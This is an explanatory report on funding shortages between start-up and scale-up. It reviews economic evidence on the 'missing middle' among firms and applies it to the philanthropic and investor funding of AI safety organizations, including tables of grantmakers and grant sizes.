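# Funding gaps between start-up and scale: the pioneer gap, the missing middle and the valley of death, and whether they affect AI safety organizations

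## What the three terms mean and how organizations are funded in stages

The pioneer gap, the missing middle and the valley of death are three names for a shortage of money that an organization meets after its first small sums and before it has a steady income. Impact investors, who want a social benefit along with a financial return, use the first term. Development economists and lenders use the second, and people in technology policy use the third. The same shortage could affect AI safety organizations, which are the nonprofits, university groups and companies that work to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, if a small grant gets a team started and then nobody pays for the next stage. Whether this happens, and to which organizations, depends on what the money is for, what kind of money it is, and who is supposed to supply it.

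### From an idea to a growing organization

Two researchers who want to test whether AI models mislead their users might at first need only about $80,000, enough for six months of living costs and some computing time while they find out whether their tests work. Savings, a prize or one small grant can cover that, and a funder loses little if the project fails.

If the tests work, the two founders need an organization. They register a legal entity, hire four people and pay a bookkeeper, which costs perhaps $800,000 a year. The fact that this cost recurs matters more than its size, because the founders have to raise next year's money while still doing this year's work.

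Later the work becomes repeatable. The team can test each new model the same way at a predictable cost, and someone outside the organization uses the results. The organization now needs managers, software that can be run by people other than those who wrote it, and a reserve against late payments. After that it grows, testing more models, hiring more staff and perhaps opening a second office. It still has to pay for each year's tests, but it also needs growth capital, which is one-time money to build the capacity to run more of them.

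In this report, a mid-stage organization is one that has used its first small grants and now needs several hundred thousand to a few million dollars a year. Its next funder is the investor, customer, government or large foundation that it expects to pay for its next stage. Follow-on funding is any money it raises after the first grant or investment, from the same source or another. Cathy Clark, who directs an impact investing programme at Duke University, describes moving from one funder to the next as a series of "handoffs" in the ImpactAlpha podcast *Cathy Clark* (2016).

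Husk Power Systems, a company that burns rice husks to supply electricity to villages in the Indian state of Bihar, needed several such handoffs. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Closing the Pioneer Gap*, its three founders built their first plant in 2007 from savings and their second with $97,500 in prizes from business plan competitions. By then they had spent nearly $170,000 and had about 800 customers. They expected investors to fund them next, but investors still thought the business too young and too risky. The Shell Foundation gave Husk $2.3 million in grants between 2008 and 2011, tied to results that investors wanted to see. The first grant called for three more plants in six months. In late 2008, with about ten plants running, Husk was ready for investors, and Acumen Fund, an impact investor, led a $1.65 million round. Of the 71 companies in Acumen's portfolio,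 67 received grants while they were still planning, testing or preparing to expand.

Writers divide the sequence differently. The scheme behind the Husk story has four stages: blueprint, validate, prepare and scale. A white paper summarized in MacArthur Foundation's *Echoing Green Report* also has four: seed, early, growth and scale. It reports that grants remain important in all four, though they make up a smaller share of the money in mature organizations. For technology, *Between Invention and Innovation* (Branscomb and Auerswald, 2002) uses five stages: basic research, proof of concept, early-stage technology development, product development, and production and marketing. The corporate managers and venture capitalists whom consultants interviewed for that study mostly accepted the stages but objected to showing them as a straight line, since real projects return to earlier stages and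 run several streams of work at once.

The labels are also a poor guide to how much money a round raises. John Taylor of the National Venture Capital Association told one of the study's workshops that in early 1999 Internet companies were raising $25 million or $30 million in "seed" and early rounds, much of it for advertising. It is safer to ask what an organization needs the money for than what its founders or investors call the round.

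### Kinds of money

A grant is money that the recipient does not repay. The recipient may spend a restricted grant only on a named project, but may spend an unrestricted grant on anything within the organization's mission. The two researchers above could hold $1 million in restricted grants for a particular set of tests and still have no money to hire a finance manager or try a new idea.

Borrowers must repay loans with interest, so lenders look for property they can seize or income that will cover the payments. A contract brings in income for a defined service, such as testing one model before its release, but the customer has no particular reason to pay for the organization's growth.

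An investor who buys shares, by contrast, owns part of the company, with a vote in how it runs and a claim on its profits. The company owes shareholders nothing if it fails, but their gain from one that succeeds can make up for losses on several that fail, which is why shares suit young and risky companies.

A nonprofit cannot sell shares. The legal scholar Hansmann, in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation*, derives this from what he calls the nondistribution constraint, which lets a nonprofit earn a profit but not distribute it to the people who control it. A share would violate the constraint because it gives its holder both control and a claim on earnings. A nonprofit's only sources of capital are therefore debt, donations and retained earnings (surpluses kept from earlier years).

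Hansmann argues that each source has limits. Donations tend to fall short because each donor can benefit from what others give without contributing. Lenders rarely supply close to all the capital that even an ordinary company needs, and they are more cautious with nonprofits. A higher interest rate can compensate a lender for some risk, but it also makes default more likely, and each default means a costly foreclosure or renegotiation. Retained earnings pay for expansion directly and reassure lenders, but an organization must first have a surplus.

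The constraint also affects who looks for promising organizations. An investor who pays for a company's second stage owns part of the company and gains if it grows, so the investor has a reason to search early, examine the company closely and help it find the next investor. A foundation that pays for a nonprofit's second stage may care a great deal about the result, but if the nonprofit grows tenfold, the foundation gets no financial return and is more likely to be asked for a larger grant.

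Contributions, gifts and grants made up only 15 percent of the revenue of American nonprofits in 1976, according to a figure Hansmann cites, and most of the rest came from sales. A hospital or nursing home can charge its patients, but a group that publishes research for anyone to read has much less to sell, so the lack of shareholders hurts it more.

### The three terms

The pioneer gap is the shortage of money for firms testing a new business model that serves poor customers, before investors find them attractive. *From Blueprint to Scale* (Koh, Karamchandani and Katz, 2012), a report by the consultancy Monitor Group with Acumen, brought the term into use in impact investing. The next funder is typically an impact investor. Husk, for example, had to string its own wires, build its own payment system and train its own mechanics to serve customers who could pay only a little.

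The missing middle has two meanings. Economists use it to describe an economy with fewer mid-sized firms than expected, though they disagree about whether the data show such a shortage. Brookings' *Beyond Microfinance* describes the pattern as a very large number of informal micro-enterprises and perhaps a handful of larger firms. Business Fights Poverty's *Financing the Missing Middle* reports that small and medium enterprises contribute 17 percent of national output in low-income countries, compared with 50 percent in rich ones.

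In finance, the missing middle consists of firms too large for microloans but too small for the next funders, banks and investment funds. According to ImpactAlpha, these firms seek between $20,000 and $2 million and are too small for private equity, too staid for venture capital and too risky for banks. Estimates of the total shortfall depend heavily on whom they count. *Enterprise Segmentation Report* (Omidyar Network, 2020) cites $930 billion for small and medium enterprises in low- and lower-middle-income countries, while *Scaling Access to Finance* (Avakyan, 2019) cites nearly $5.2 trillion for developing countries as a whole.

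The valley of death is the stage between publicly funded research and a product that private investors or customers will pay for. The term is used in technology policy, and Branscomb and Auerswald associate the image with Vern Ehlers, a member of the US Congress. Gerald Adolph, a consultant at one of their workshops, described it as the point when a project has cost a company enough for management to ask what it will get in return, but the team can't yet answer. Most of the money for this stage in the United States came from wealthy individuals (angel investors), corporations and the federal government, rather than from venture capital firms. Part of the federal share goes through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which reserves part of the larger agencies' research budgets for small firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs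 Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

Writers often treat the terms as synonyms. Saldinger (2014), in *More seed capital key to bridge the 'pioneer gap' for social business*, uses both "pioneer gap" and "valley of death" for the trouble social entrepreneurs have paying for expansion after a successful test. Omidyar Network includes both early-stage ventures and businesses with moderate growth prospects in the missing middle. A company like Husk could therefore fit all three terms.

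Still, the obstacles and their remedies differ. A miller in Tanzania who wants to buy a maize mill, for example, has proven technology and existing customers, but the business keeps semi-formal accounts and has little to pledge for a loan. Equity for Africa, which has set up a leasing institution for small businesses in Tanzania, addresses this by keeping legal title to the machine until the miller has paid for it, according to the Business Fights Poverty article. Such a lease would have done little for Husk, whose founders had to build a market from nothing, and would do nothing for a chemist who does not yet know whether a new battery material will survive production. A funder that mistakes one of these problems for another may misdirect its money.

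### AI safety organizations and their next funders

Some AI safety organizations are nonprofit research and policy groups that study how AI systems fail, develop methods to control them or advise governments on rules. Their next funder is usually a large philanthropy. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder on Manifund's list of AI safety grantmakers, with roughly $400 million donated in 2025 and about $1 billion expected in 2026.

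Training programmes teach newcomers or pair them with experienced researchers. They could charge their students, or the employers who later hire them, but fees would keep out some of the people they most want to attract. Philanthropies are the more likely next funder here too. For example, Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

Academic groups have an easier start, because a university already pays the professor and owns the building. They lack money for students, engineers and computing. Their next funder is a government agency or a foundation that supports research. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which supports research on how to make AI systems follow human intent, and puts the total funding at £27 million. The directory page *Funding*, last updated in March 2026, lists Schmidt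 Sciences as offering between $300,000 and $1 million for work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and up to $5 million in a broader programme.

Companies sell evaluations of what a model can do, protection against theft or misuse, or interpretability software. They can issue shares, so their money comes first from angel investors or venture capital firms and later, if things go well, from customers. The customers may be AI developers, governments or ordinary businesses that use AI.

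Evaluation companies are in an awkward position in this market because the obvious buyer of a test is the developer whose model has to pass it. Developers also fund evaluators through donations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid into an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An evaluator may therefore test the models of a developer that is also its customer and donor.

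Hansmann argues that buyers turn to nonprofits when they cannot easily judge the quality of what they are paying for, because a nonprofit has less to gain from cheating them. Few outsiders can tell a careful test of an AI model from a careless one, which may be one reason some evaluators stay nonprofit despite the difficulty of raising capital.

### When a gap is a market failure

A shortage of money may only mean that funders are being selective, although all three terms suggest that something has gone wrong. Branscomb and Auerswald disliked the image of a barren valley for this reason and proposed a "Darwinian Sea" instead, where many ideas compete and a few survive. Hansmann similarly argues that nonprofits' difficulty in raising capital does not by itself justify a subsidy, which would be wasted if they had no advantage over companies.

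A gap in the middle is different from a general shortage of funding. Ford, Koutsky and Spiwak (2007) argue in *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence* that a valley exists only if money is easier to find both before and after the stage in question. Risk and uncertainty are present at every stage, so they can explain why investors put too little into research as a whole, but not why funding dips at one stage.

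There is a market failure only if worthwhile organizations go unfunded, however many others stay small. An organization is worthwhile in this sense if the benefits of its next stage to everyone, not just the funder, exceed the costs, including the good the same money could have done elsewhere. Suppose that 100 AI safety organizations receive a small first grant, and that only eight have grown beyond it five years later. Funders may have rightly concluded that the money would do more good elsewhere than in the other 92. Or 20 of the 92 may have deserved to grow but found no funder. The number of small organizations would be the same in both cases.

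## How to tell a funding gap from an ordinary scarcity of mid-sized organizations

Economists who study firms in poor countries mostly agree that mid-sized firms are scarcer there than in rich countries. Scarcity alone does not show that anything is holding firms back, so economists have tried three ways to find out.

The simplest test is to plot firms by size and look for a dip between a peak of small firms and a peak of large ones. The second is to compare employment in mid-sized firms with what a standard mathematical curve predicts. The third is to ask whether an extra dollar achieves more in a mid-sized firm than in a smaller or larger one. Only the third directly addresses whether funders are missing good opportunities, and it is the hardest to carry out.

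### Looking for two peaks

If an obstacle stops most firms from growing past 20 workers, but the few that get past it grow freely, firms should cluster below 20 workers and again well above. Hsieh and Olken (2014), in *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, looked for this pattern among manufacturers in India, Indonesia and Mexico. They chose these countries because the available records represented every manufacturer, including informal businesses with no employees except the owner's family. Many of the usual sources leave these businesses out. A widely used Chilean survey covers only manufacturers with more than ten employees, and the World Bank's enterprise surveys cover only formal firms.

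They found no second peak in any of the three countries. The number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, whether one plots all firms with up to 200 workers, only those with 50 to 200, or only those with 200 to 3,000. The most common size for a manufacturer in each country is one worker, compared with about 45 in the United States. Both mid-sized and large firms are therefore scarce by American standards.

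The belief in a gap came largely from a table in a survey article that the economist James Tybout published in 2000. For most countries it sorts manufacturing workers into three groups, according to whether their firm has fewer than 10 workers, 10 to 49, or 50 or more. In Indonesia in 1977, the three groups held 77, 7 and 16 percent of workers. When Hsieh and Olken sorted their own newer data in the same way, the dip in the middle came back, but only for workers:

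| | 1–9 workers | 10–49 workers | 50 or more workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| India 2011, share of firms | 97.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| India 2011, share of workers | 64.8% | 12.1% | 23.1% |
| Indonesia 2006, share of firms | 96.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Indonesia 2006, share of workers | 54.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| Mexico 2008, share of firms | 91.7% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Mexico 2008, share of workers | 22.5% | 10.6% | 67.0% |

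The dip appears because the table counts workers and uses very wide groups. Large Indonesian firms are only 0.4 percent of all firms, but the average one has roughly 20 times as many workers as the average firm in the middle group, so counting workers gives them far more weight. The top group also has no upper limit, so it includes both workshops with 50 workers and factories with thousands, while the middle group covers only firms with 10 to 49 workers. The dip disappears if one counts firms, even with the three wide groups, or if one counts workers but sorts them into groups ten workers wide.

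Hsieh and Olken argue for counting firms, because theories about credit or regulation are about whether a firm can grow. The share of workers instead shows where a typical worker is employed.

Hsieh and Olken also looked for the effects of particular rules. If a tax or regulation applies only above a certain size, some firms should stay just below it, which economists call bunching. Indian firms with more than 100 non-managerial workers need government permission to lay anyone off, and commentators have blamed this rule for keeping Indian firms small. Hsieh and Olken counted 1,370 firms with 97 to 100 workers and 1,013 with 101 to 104. The difference is 357 firms in a country with more than 17 million manufacturers, and some of it would exist without the rule, since the number of firms falls as size increases.

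In Mexico, firms with sales below 2 million pesos (about $125,000) could pay a flat tax of about 2 percent of sales, while those above owed a 15 percent value-added tax, a 38 percent income tax and a 35 percent payroll tax. Firms did not bunch just below the threshold, even though owners had reason to keep their sales, or at least their reported sales, under it. Firms in Indonesia did not bunch below the sales level where value-added tax begins, either.

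The rules may still do harm. Hsieh and Olken point out that officials may enforce them unevenly, or that the burden may grow gradually with size. Either obstacle would hold firms back without leaving a dip or a cluster in the data, so the two-peak test can miss a real problem.

### Comparing the middle with a benchmark

Tybout (2014), in *The Missing Middle, Revisited*, objected to the two-peak test. The obstacles that firms face vary by place, change over time and often have little to do with an exact number of employees, so he would not expect a clean break in firm sizes even in a country where those obstacles do serious damage. He also doubted that three countries could settle the matter, since much of the literature on the missing middle concerns Africa. He proposed asking instead whether mid-sized firms have a smaller share than they would without such obstacles.

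For this he needed an estimate of what that economy would look like, and he assumed that its firm sizes would follow a Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the share of firms with at least x workers is x^(−k). The number k differs between countries, and a higher k means that large firms are rarer. Since a large firm employs more people than a small one, the share of workers falls more slowly than the share of firms. As long as k is above 1, firms with at least x workers employ a share x^(1−k) of all workers. The share who work in firms between sizes a and b is then the share in firms above a, minus the share in firms above b:

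predicted share = a^(1−k) − b^(1−k)

For each country, Tybout chose the k that brought the predicted shares closest to the actual ones. For India in 2011, k was 1.39. For firms with 10 to 49 workers, a is 10 and b is 50, so the formula predicts a share of 10^(−0.39) − 50^(−0.39), or 0.407 − 0.217, which is about 19 percent of workers. The actual share was 12.1 percent, 6.9 percentage points below the prediction.

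Tybout reports a larger shortfall of 8.4 points. Setting the boundaries at 9 and 49 workers reproduces his figure, because it raises the prediction to 20.5 percent. Moving each boundary by one worker changes the estimated gap by about a fifth, though India has a shortfall either way.

The formula also helps to explain the old table. With Mexico's k of 1.11, it predicts that the three groups will hold about 22, 13 and 65 percent of workers. The middle group is the smallest even though a Pareto distribution has no gap. A low share in the middle is therefore evidence of a gap only if it is lower than a distribution without one would produce.

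Tybout calculated that Indonesia's middle was 8.5 points below the benchmark and Mexico's only 3 points below. He then repeated the calculation with other data, in which the middle meant firms with 50 to 200 workers. India's shortfall shrank to 2.9 points and Indonesia's to 4.8, while the Philippines fell short by 3.2. China was 15.4 points above the benchmark, although it was not much richer than Indonesia at the time. Tybout suggests that China was unusually industrialized for its income and made many of its goods for richer countries.

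The benchmark has serious weaknesses. American manufacturing, which one might expect to resemble an economy with few obstacles, has a middle 13.4 points larger than the benchmark predicts. The Pareto distribution may be the wrong shape for manufacturing, in which case the benchmark could understate or overstate the shortfalls in India and Indonesia.

Tybout lets k vary because poor countries have small firms for reasons other than obstacles to growth, such as the products people buy and the low share of people who live in cities. But an obstacle that keeps every firm a little smaller would also raise k. The benchmark would then shift along with the actual distribution, and the obstacle would not show up as a gap.

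Even convincing evidence of a shortfall of mid-sized organizations would not show what caused it. Tybout says that strong conclusions about the causes, or about how far policy is to blame, require studying each country in detail.

### Measuring what extra money achieves

A funder deciding whether to pay for growth wants to know what the next dollar would achieve, which economists call the marginal return. If mid-sized firms are short of capital, their marginal return should be higher than that of firms that can raise what they need. Survey data rarely show marginal returns, so Hsieh and Olken instead used the average product of capital, which is a firm's value added (roughly, its output minus the materials it bought) divided by all its capital.

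They found that the average products of capital and labour both rise with firm size. If small firms were short of capital, the little they have should be especially productive, and if mid-sized firms were held back, the average product should be highest among them. They found neither pattern. They conclude that large firms probably face the greater obstacles, perhaps because taxes and regulations are easier to enforce against them. If so, programmes that help only small firms, such as microcredit, could make matters worse by giving owners another reason to stay small.

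The conclusion depends on the average product being a good guide to the marginal return. Hsieh and Olken acknowledge that this is true only under restrictive assumptions, including that firms have no fixed costs and use capital and labour in the same proportions. For example, a tailor might earn little from her one old sewing machine, and a second would add nothing because she can't use both at once. But an industrial machine and two assistants might triple her profits. Her average product is low even though a large enough investment would have a high return. The pioneer gap and the missing middle are both supposed to affect firms like hers, which need a large sum to grow and would gain little from a small one.

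Large firms may have high average products because they can charge more. Hsieh and Olken thought this unlikely, since larger firms did not have higher sales relative to their spending on materials. But *Wedges* (Bergquist, Lashkari and Verhoogen, 2026), a review of research on why returns differ between firms, reports that larger firms in many settings do charge higher markups and also pay workers less relative to what they produce.

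Experiments avoid these problems by giving money to randomly chosen firms and comparing them with firms that got none. *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2008) reports such an experiment with 408 tiny businesses in Sri Lanka, such as grocery shops, bicycle repairers and lace makers. None had paid employees, and all had less than about $1,000 in capital, excluding land and buildings. The researchers assigned 228 of them a grant of about $100 or $200, in cash or as equipment the owner chose. These grants were large for the businesses, since the median one had only about $180 invested. The researchers then surveyed the owners every three months for two years.

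The grants earned 4.6 to 5.3 percent a month, or roughly 60 percent a year, when market interest rates were 12 to 18 percent a year. Returns were higher for owners who did better on a memory test or had fewer wage earners in the household, which suggests that a lack of credit had held them back. The grants produced no positive return in businesses owned by women, which made up almost half of the sample.

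However, the grants did not increase the hours worked by anyone other than the owner. A grocer who buys more stock and earns more from it may still be running a one-person shop years later. Returns may also fall quickly as a business grows. De Mel and colleagues cite estimates that, among small firms in Mexico, capital earned about 15 percent a month in those with less than $200 invested, but only 40 to 60 percent a year in those with more than $500. High returns on the first $100 are weak evidence that $50,000 would help a firm become mid-sized.

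A business plan competition in Nigeria provided a test with grants of that size. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) followed its first round, which began in 2011 and attracted almost 24,000 applications. The organizers invited the best 6,000 applicants to a four-day course and then scored the business plans that 4,510 of them submitted. The highest-scoring plans won outright. From the next 1,841, McKenzie drew 729 winners at random. The average grant was about $50,000, and the organizers paid it in four parts, the last two of which depended on meeting modest targets for sales and hiring.

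Three years after applying, winners who had wanted to start a firm were 37 percentage points more likely than losers to be running one. They were also 23 points more likely to have a firm with at least ten workers, which only 11 percent of losers had. Among applicants who already had a firm, winning raised the chance of having at least ten workers by 21 points, from 17 percent. In 2016, during a recession and more than three years after the last payments, the gains had shrunk to 11 points for new firms and 13 for existing ones.

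McKenzie found little change in the winners' confidence, contacts or access to mentors. But the winners owned far more equipment and stock than the losers, and they had usually hired more people than the targets required, so the money itself was probably responsible. The prize also did little to attract other funders. In the second year, new firms that had won were 2.6 percentage points more likely than losers to have sold shares to an investor, but existing firms that had won were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a formal loan.

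The extra capital earned between 0.4 and 3.4 percent a month, depending on the type of firm and the method of calculation. McKenzie compares this with interest rates of about 20 percent a year, after inflation, for small and medium firms. The average winner could therefore just about have afforded a loan, but some did far better than others and some failed. A bank loses money on the failures without sharing in the successes, so it has good reason not to lend if it can't tell in advance which firms will fail. Selling shares would suit such firms better, but few had done so.

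The Nigerian experiment is good evidence that some promising firms stay small because they lack money. It doesn't show that money is more useful in the middle than elsewhere, because McKenzie did not randomly assign grants of different sizes. The tiny grants in Sri Lanka produced more profit per dollar, though the countries and the firms were very different. A funder who cares about jobs might still prefer the Nigerian programme, which created about one job in the winning firms for every $8,500 spent. Some of those jobs may have displaced jobs at competing firms, which McKenzie could check only indirectly.

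How the applicants were selected also matters. Even the Nigerians who lost the draw had passed two rounds of judging, and about two-thirds of those in the experiment had been to university. If the organizers had drawn 729 names from all 24,000 applications, the effect might have been much smaller.

### Newer evidence on larger firms

Researchers can rarely afford to give a firm with 100 employees enough money to make a difference, so they study larger firms by looking for policy changes that happened to give some of them more credit. Bergquist and colleagues review several such studies. India requires banks to direct 40 percent of their lending to "priority" borrowers, which include smaller firms. Banerjee and Duflo (2014) report that when the government raised the size limit, the newly eligible firms borrowed more and sold more. If these firms already had all the credit they wanted, they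 would have used the cheap loans to replace expensive ones and left their output unchanged. Banerjee and Duflo estimate that the borrowed capital earned 89 percent a year after interest.

A later study by Finlay (2025) weakens this evidence for a gap above the smallest firms, because it found that exporters, which tend to be larger, accounted for the effect. Bau and Matray (2023) found that when India relaxed its limits on foreign ownership, the firms where capital had been most productive gained the most, and these also tended to be large. In Brazil, however, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2024) found that smaller and younger firms pay higher interest rates even after allowing for their risk of default. Bergquist and colleagues consider the evidence too thin and mixed to say whether small or large firms are shorter of capital.

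They also warn against treating every difference in returns as a market failure. Expansion takes time, so a firm with a newly successful product may earn high returns until its new factory opens. Efficiency depends on the value of an investment over its whole life, so returns in any one year can differ between firms even when nobody could have allocated the money better. A mid-sized organization that could obviously use more money this year may just be partway through an expansion.

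### Data for grant-funded organizations

To look for two peaks among AI safety organizations, one would need the yearly budget of every organization, including individuals on personal grants and projects that use another charity's legal entity. Leaving these out would repeat the mistake of surveying only registered factories. One would also have to count organizations rather than dollars. For example, a field might have 150 organizations that spend $200,000 each, 20 that spend $1 million and four that spend $20 million. The number of organizations falls steadily with size, but the three groups spend $30 million, $20 million and $80 million in total, so a chart of spending would show a missing middle. In a field this small, an empty range of budgets could also easily be a coincidence.

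Funders' rules might cause budgets to bunch. If small-grant programmes cap grants at a fixed amount, many organizations may have budgets just below what those programmes can support and few just above. This pattern would be visible in exact budgets but not in the broad ranges that directories often use.

A benchmark for AI safety is harder to find, because manufacturing is a poor model for research groups and the field is so young that many organizations have had little time to grow. A better comparison for the nonprofits would be research and policy groups in older fields when they were the same age, and for the companies, young firms that sell other kinds of security or testing software. Without such data, one could fall back on Tybout's formula, but its smallest firm has one worker, so one would first have to choose a minimum budget. With a minimum of $100,000 and, purely for illustration,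 India's k of 1.39, the formula predicts that organizations spending between $500,000 and $3 million account for about 27 percent of all spending. With a minimum of $50,000, the prediction falls to about 20 percent.

Measuring what extra money achieves would be somewhat easier for companies than for nonprofits, because companies have sales and profits. But profits leave out spillovers, the benefits to people who did not pay for the work, such as greater public safety if a company's test finds a dangerous flaw. A nonprofit that gives its research away may have no sales, so its funders would have to agree on another measure, such as how many developers adopt its tests or how many of its trainees still work in the field three years later.

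Funders would also need to track the applicants they reject. A funder could copy the Nigerian organizers by funding the strongest applicants outright and drawing lots among the next group, whom the judges can't confidently rank. A funder unwilling to do that could compare applicants just above its cutoff with those just below (a regression discontinuity), assuming they are otherwise alike. It would have to keep the scores of rejected applicants and ask those applicants later what they had achieved. To learn whether mid-sized grants differ from others in their effects, funders would have to repeat the comparison for small, medium and large grants. McKenzie had 1,841 applicants in his draw, whereas a funder that considers 30 mid-stage organizations a year would need many years of records, or other funders' records as well, to detect anything but a very large effect.

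## How much money AI safety organizations can get at each size

Nobody has published the budgets of all AI safety organizations, so the tests described above can't yet be run on them. But many funders publish their grants, which show how much money is available in small, medium and large sums. An organization that needs about $1 million a year has several possible funders, but in 2025 one of them gave more than all the others combined.

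### Dollars and grants by funder

The fullest public summary is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1. Manifund, a public platform where donors fund projects, compiled it from announcements and grant databases, and made estimates where funders publish nothing. The averages below are total dollars divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
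|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | unpublished | | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | 88 | $390,000 | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | unpublished | | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | unpublished | | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
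| Manifund | $6 million | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund (now the Transformative AI Fund) | $1.2 million | 20 | $58,000 | $4 million |
| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | 17 | $560 | $11 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | unpublished | unpublished | | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | | | $45 million |
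| GTR AI Safety Fund | unpublished | unpublished | | $10 million |

The rows overlap. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Without adjusting for the overlap, the 2025 column adds up to about $565 million, of which Coefficient gave 72 percent. Coefficient gave about 12 times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grants mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn.

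Coefficient's total is uncertain because the $409 million combines its AI fund with a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and because its public database omits some grants. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million. Manifund puts the 2025 figure for the same three areas at $351 million. By these figures, Coefficient's giving in those areas roughly doubled in a year.

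The $1 billion expected in 2026 covers biosecurity as well as AI, and it may be too high. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes. According to The Next Web (2026), about half of that goes to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That would leave about $1 billion for everything else, including animal welfare, so the $1 billion for catastrophic risks can be right only if it includes money that Coefficient has committed but will pay in later years.

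### Results since August 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its main 2026 round on September 30 and later revised it slightly downward. By mid-October the round stood at $63.13 million in 115 grants, an average of about $549,000. The organizers had expected $14 million to $28 million. Most of the excess came from one of the three panels of evaluators. The fund had budgeted $2 million to $4 million for each of the two smaller panels, but one of them recommended $31.22 million in grants.

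Tallinn funded $34.1 million of the 2026 round, almost exactly what the fund recommended he give in 2025. The other $29 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined for the first time. He and Cari Tuna are also the main source of Coefficient's money. The round lets applicants apply to evaluators other than Coefficient's, but much of its money comes from the same source.

Lightcone Commons, a new service that uses part-time evaluators to advise several donors at once, closed applications for its first round on August 23. Its organizers originally expected to advise on $15 million to $25 million and now expect about $45 million. As of November 1, they had not published a list of recipients, though the forecasting company Manifold Markets said it had received $275,000. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not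 published them by November 1. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research, had not announced the winners of its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals.

### Why average grants mislead

In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to Resolution, an AI safety research organization. The grant is missing from Coefficient's database, which lists 88 grants from the two funds for 2026, averaging $3.3 million. Including it would raise the average to $5 million, even though the other 88 grants would be no larger.

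Averages also depend on what counts as a grant. BlueDot's $25.6 million is a single grant that works out at about $8.5 million a year. Manifund's $41,000 is an average per project, and the average payment is smaller because several people can fund one project. For example, AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI, raised $97,000 from four Manifund regrantors, individuals who receive a budget from Manifund to spend at their discretion.

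A list of every grant avoids the first problem. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) provides one for that year's round. Half of the 88 grants were below about $240,000, well under the average of $390,000. They divide as follows:

| Size of grant | Number of grants | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | 21 | $1.4 million | 4% |
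| Over $100,000 and up to $300,000 | 29 | $5.5 million | 16% |
| Over $300,000 and up to $1 million | 30 | $16.2 million | 47% |
| Over $1 million | 8 | $11.3 million | 33% |

Almost half of the fund's money went out in mid-sized grants, between $300,000 and $1 million, and the number of grants does not dip in that range. Grant size is a poor guide to a recipient's size, though, because many recipients have other funders. FAR.AI, for example, received a recommendation of $919,000 in this round, a small fraction of the commitments it secured that year.

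About $9.7 million, or 28 percent of the total, was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute too. Applicants who accepted a pledge instead of an ordinary grant received a boost in the evaluation. Matching pledges encourage organizations to find more donors, but an organization that fails to find them receives less than the announced amount.

Coefficient makes grants as small as $12,000, so a large share of its 232 grants in 2025 may also have been mid-sized. If it spent only a tenth of its $409 million on grants of $300,000 to $1 million, those grants would total $41 million, more than the entire Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Whether there is a gap in the middle therefore depends much more on how Coefficient treats organizations of this size than on how many smaller funders specialize in them.

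### Where an organization can apply for each sum

Small grants are now the easiest to request. BlueDot gives up to $20,000 for projects, travel and events. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot answers in five days on average. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 of these grants, averaging about $3,000. It also gives seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for new projects and organizations.

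EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000. Manifund gives grants of up to $500,000, but most are far smaller. A team that starts with these funders and later needs $800,000 a year will have to raise money elsewhere.

Organizations have fewer funders to choose from at this size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both take applications and can recommend grants this large. An applicant is guaranteed a place in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round only if one of about 40 people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, first approves a quick "speculation grant". In 2026 the main round then took about five months from the deadline to the announcement.

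Halcyon Futures, which helps start organizations, offers nonprofits up to $3 million and takes inquiries by email. Coefficient has open calls for training programmes, events and similar work, but it finds most of its other grantees through its own research. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, also searches for grantees itself, as do Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, which is based in Britain and Sweden. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

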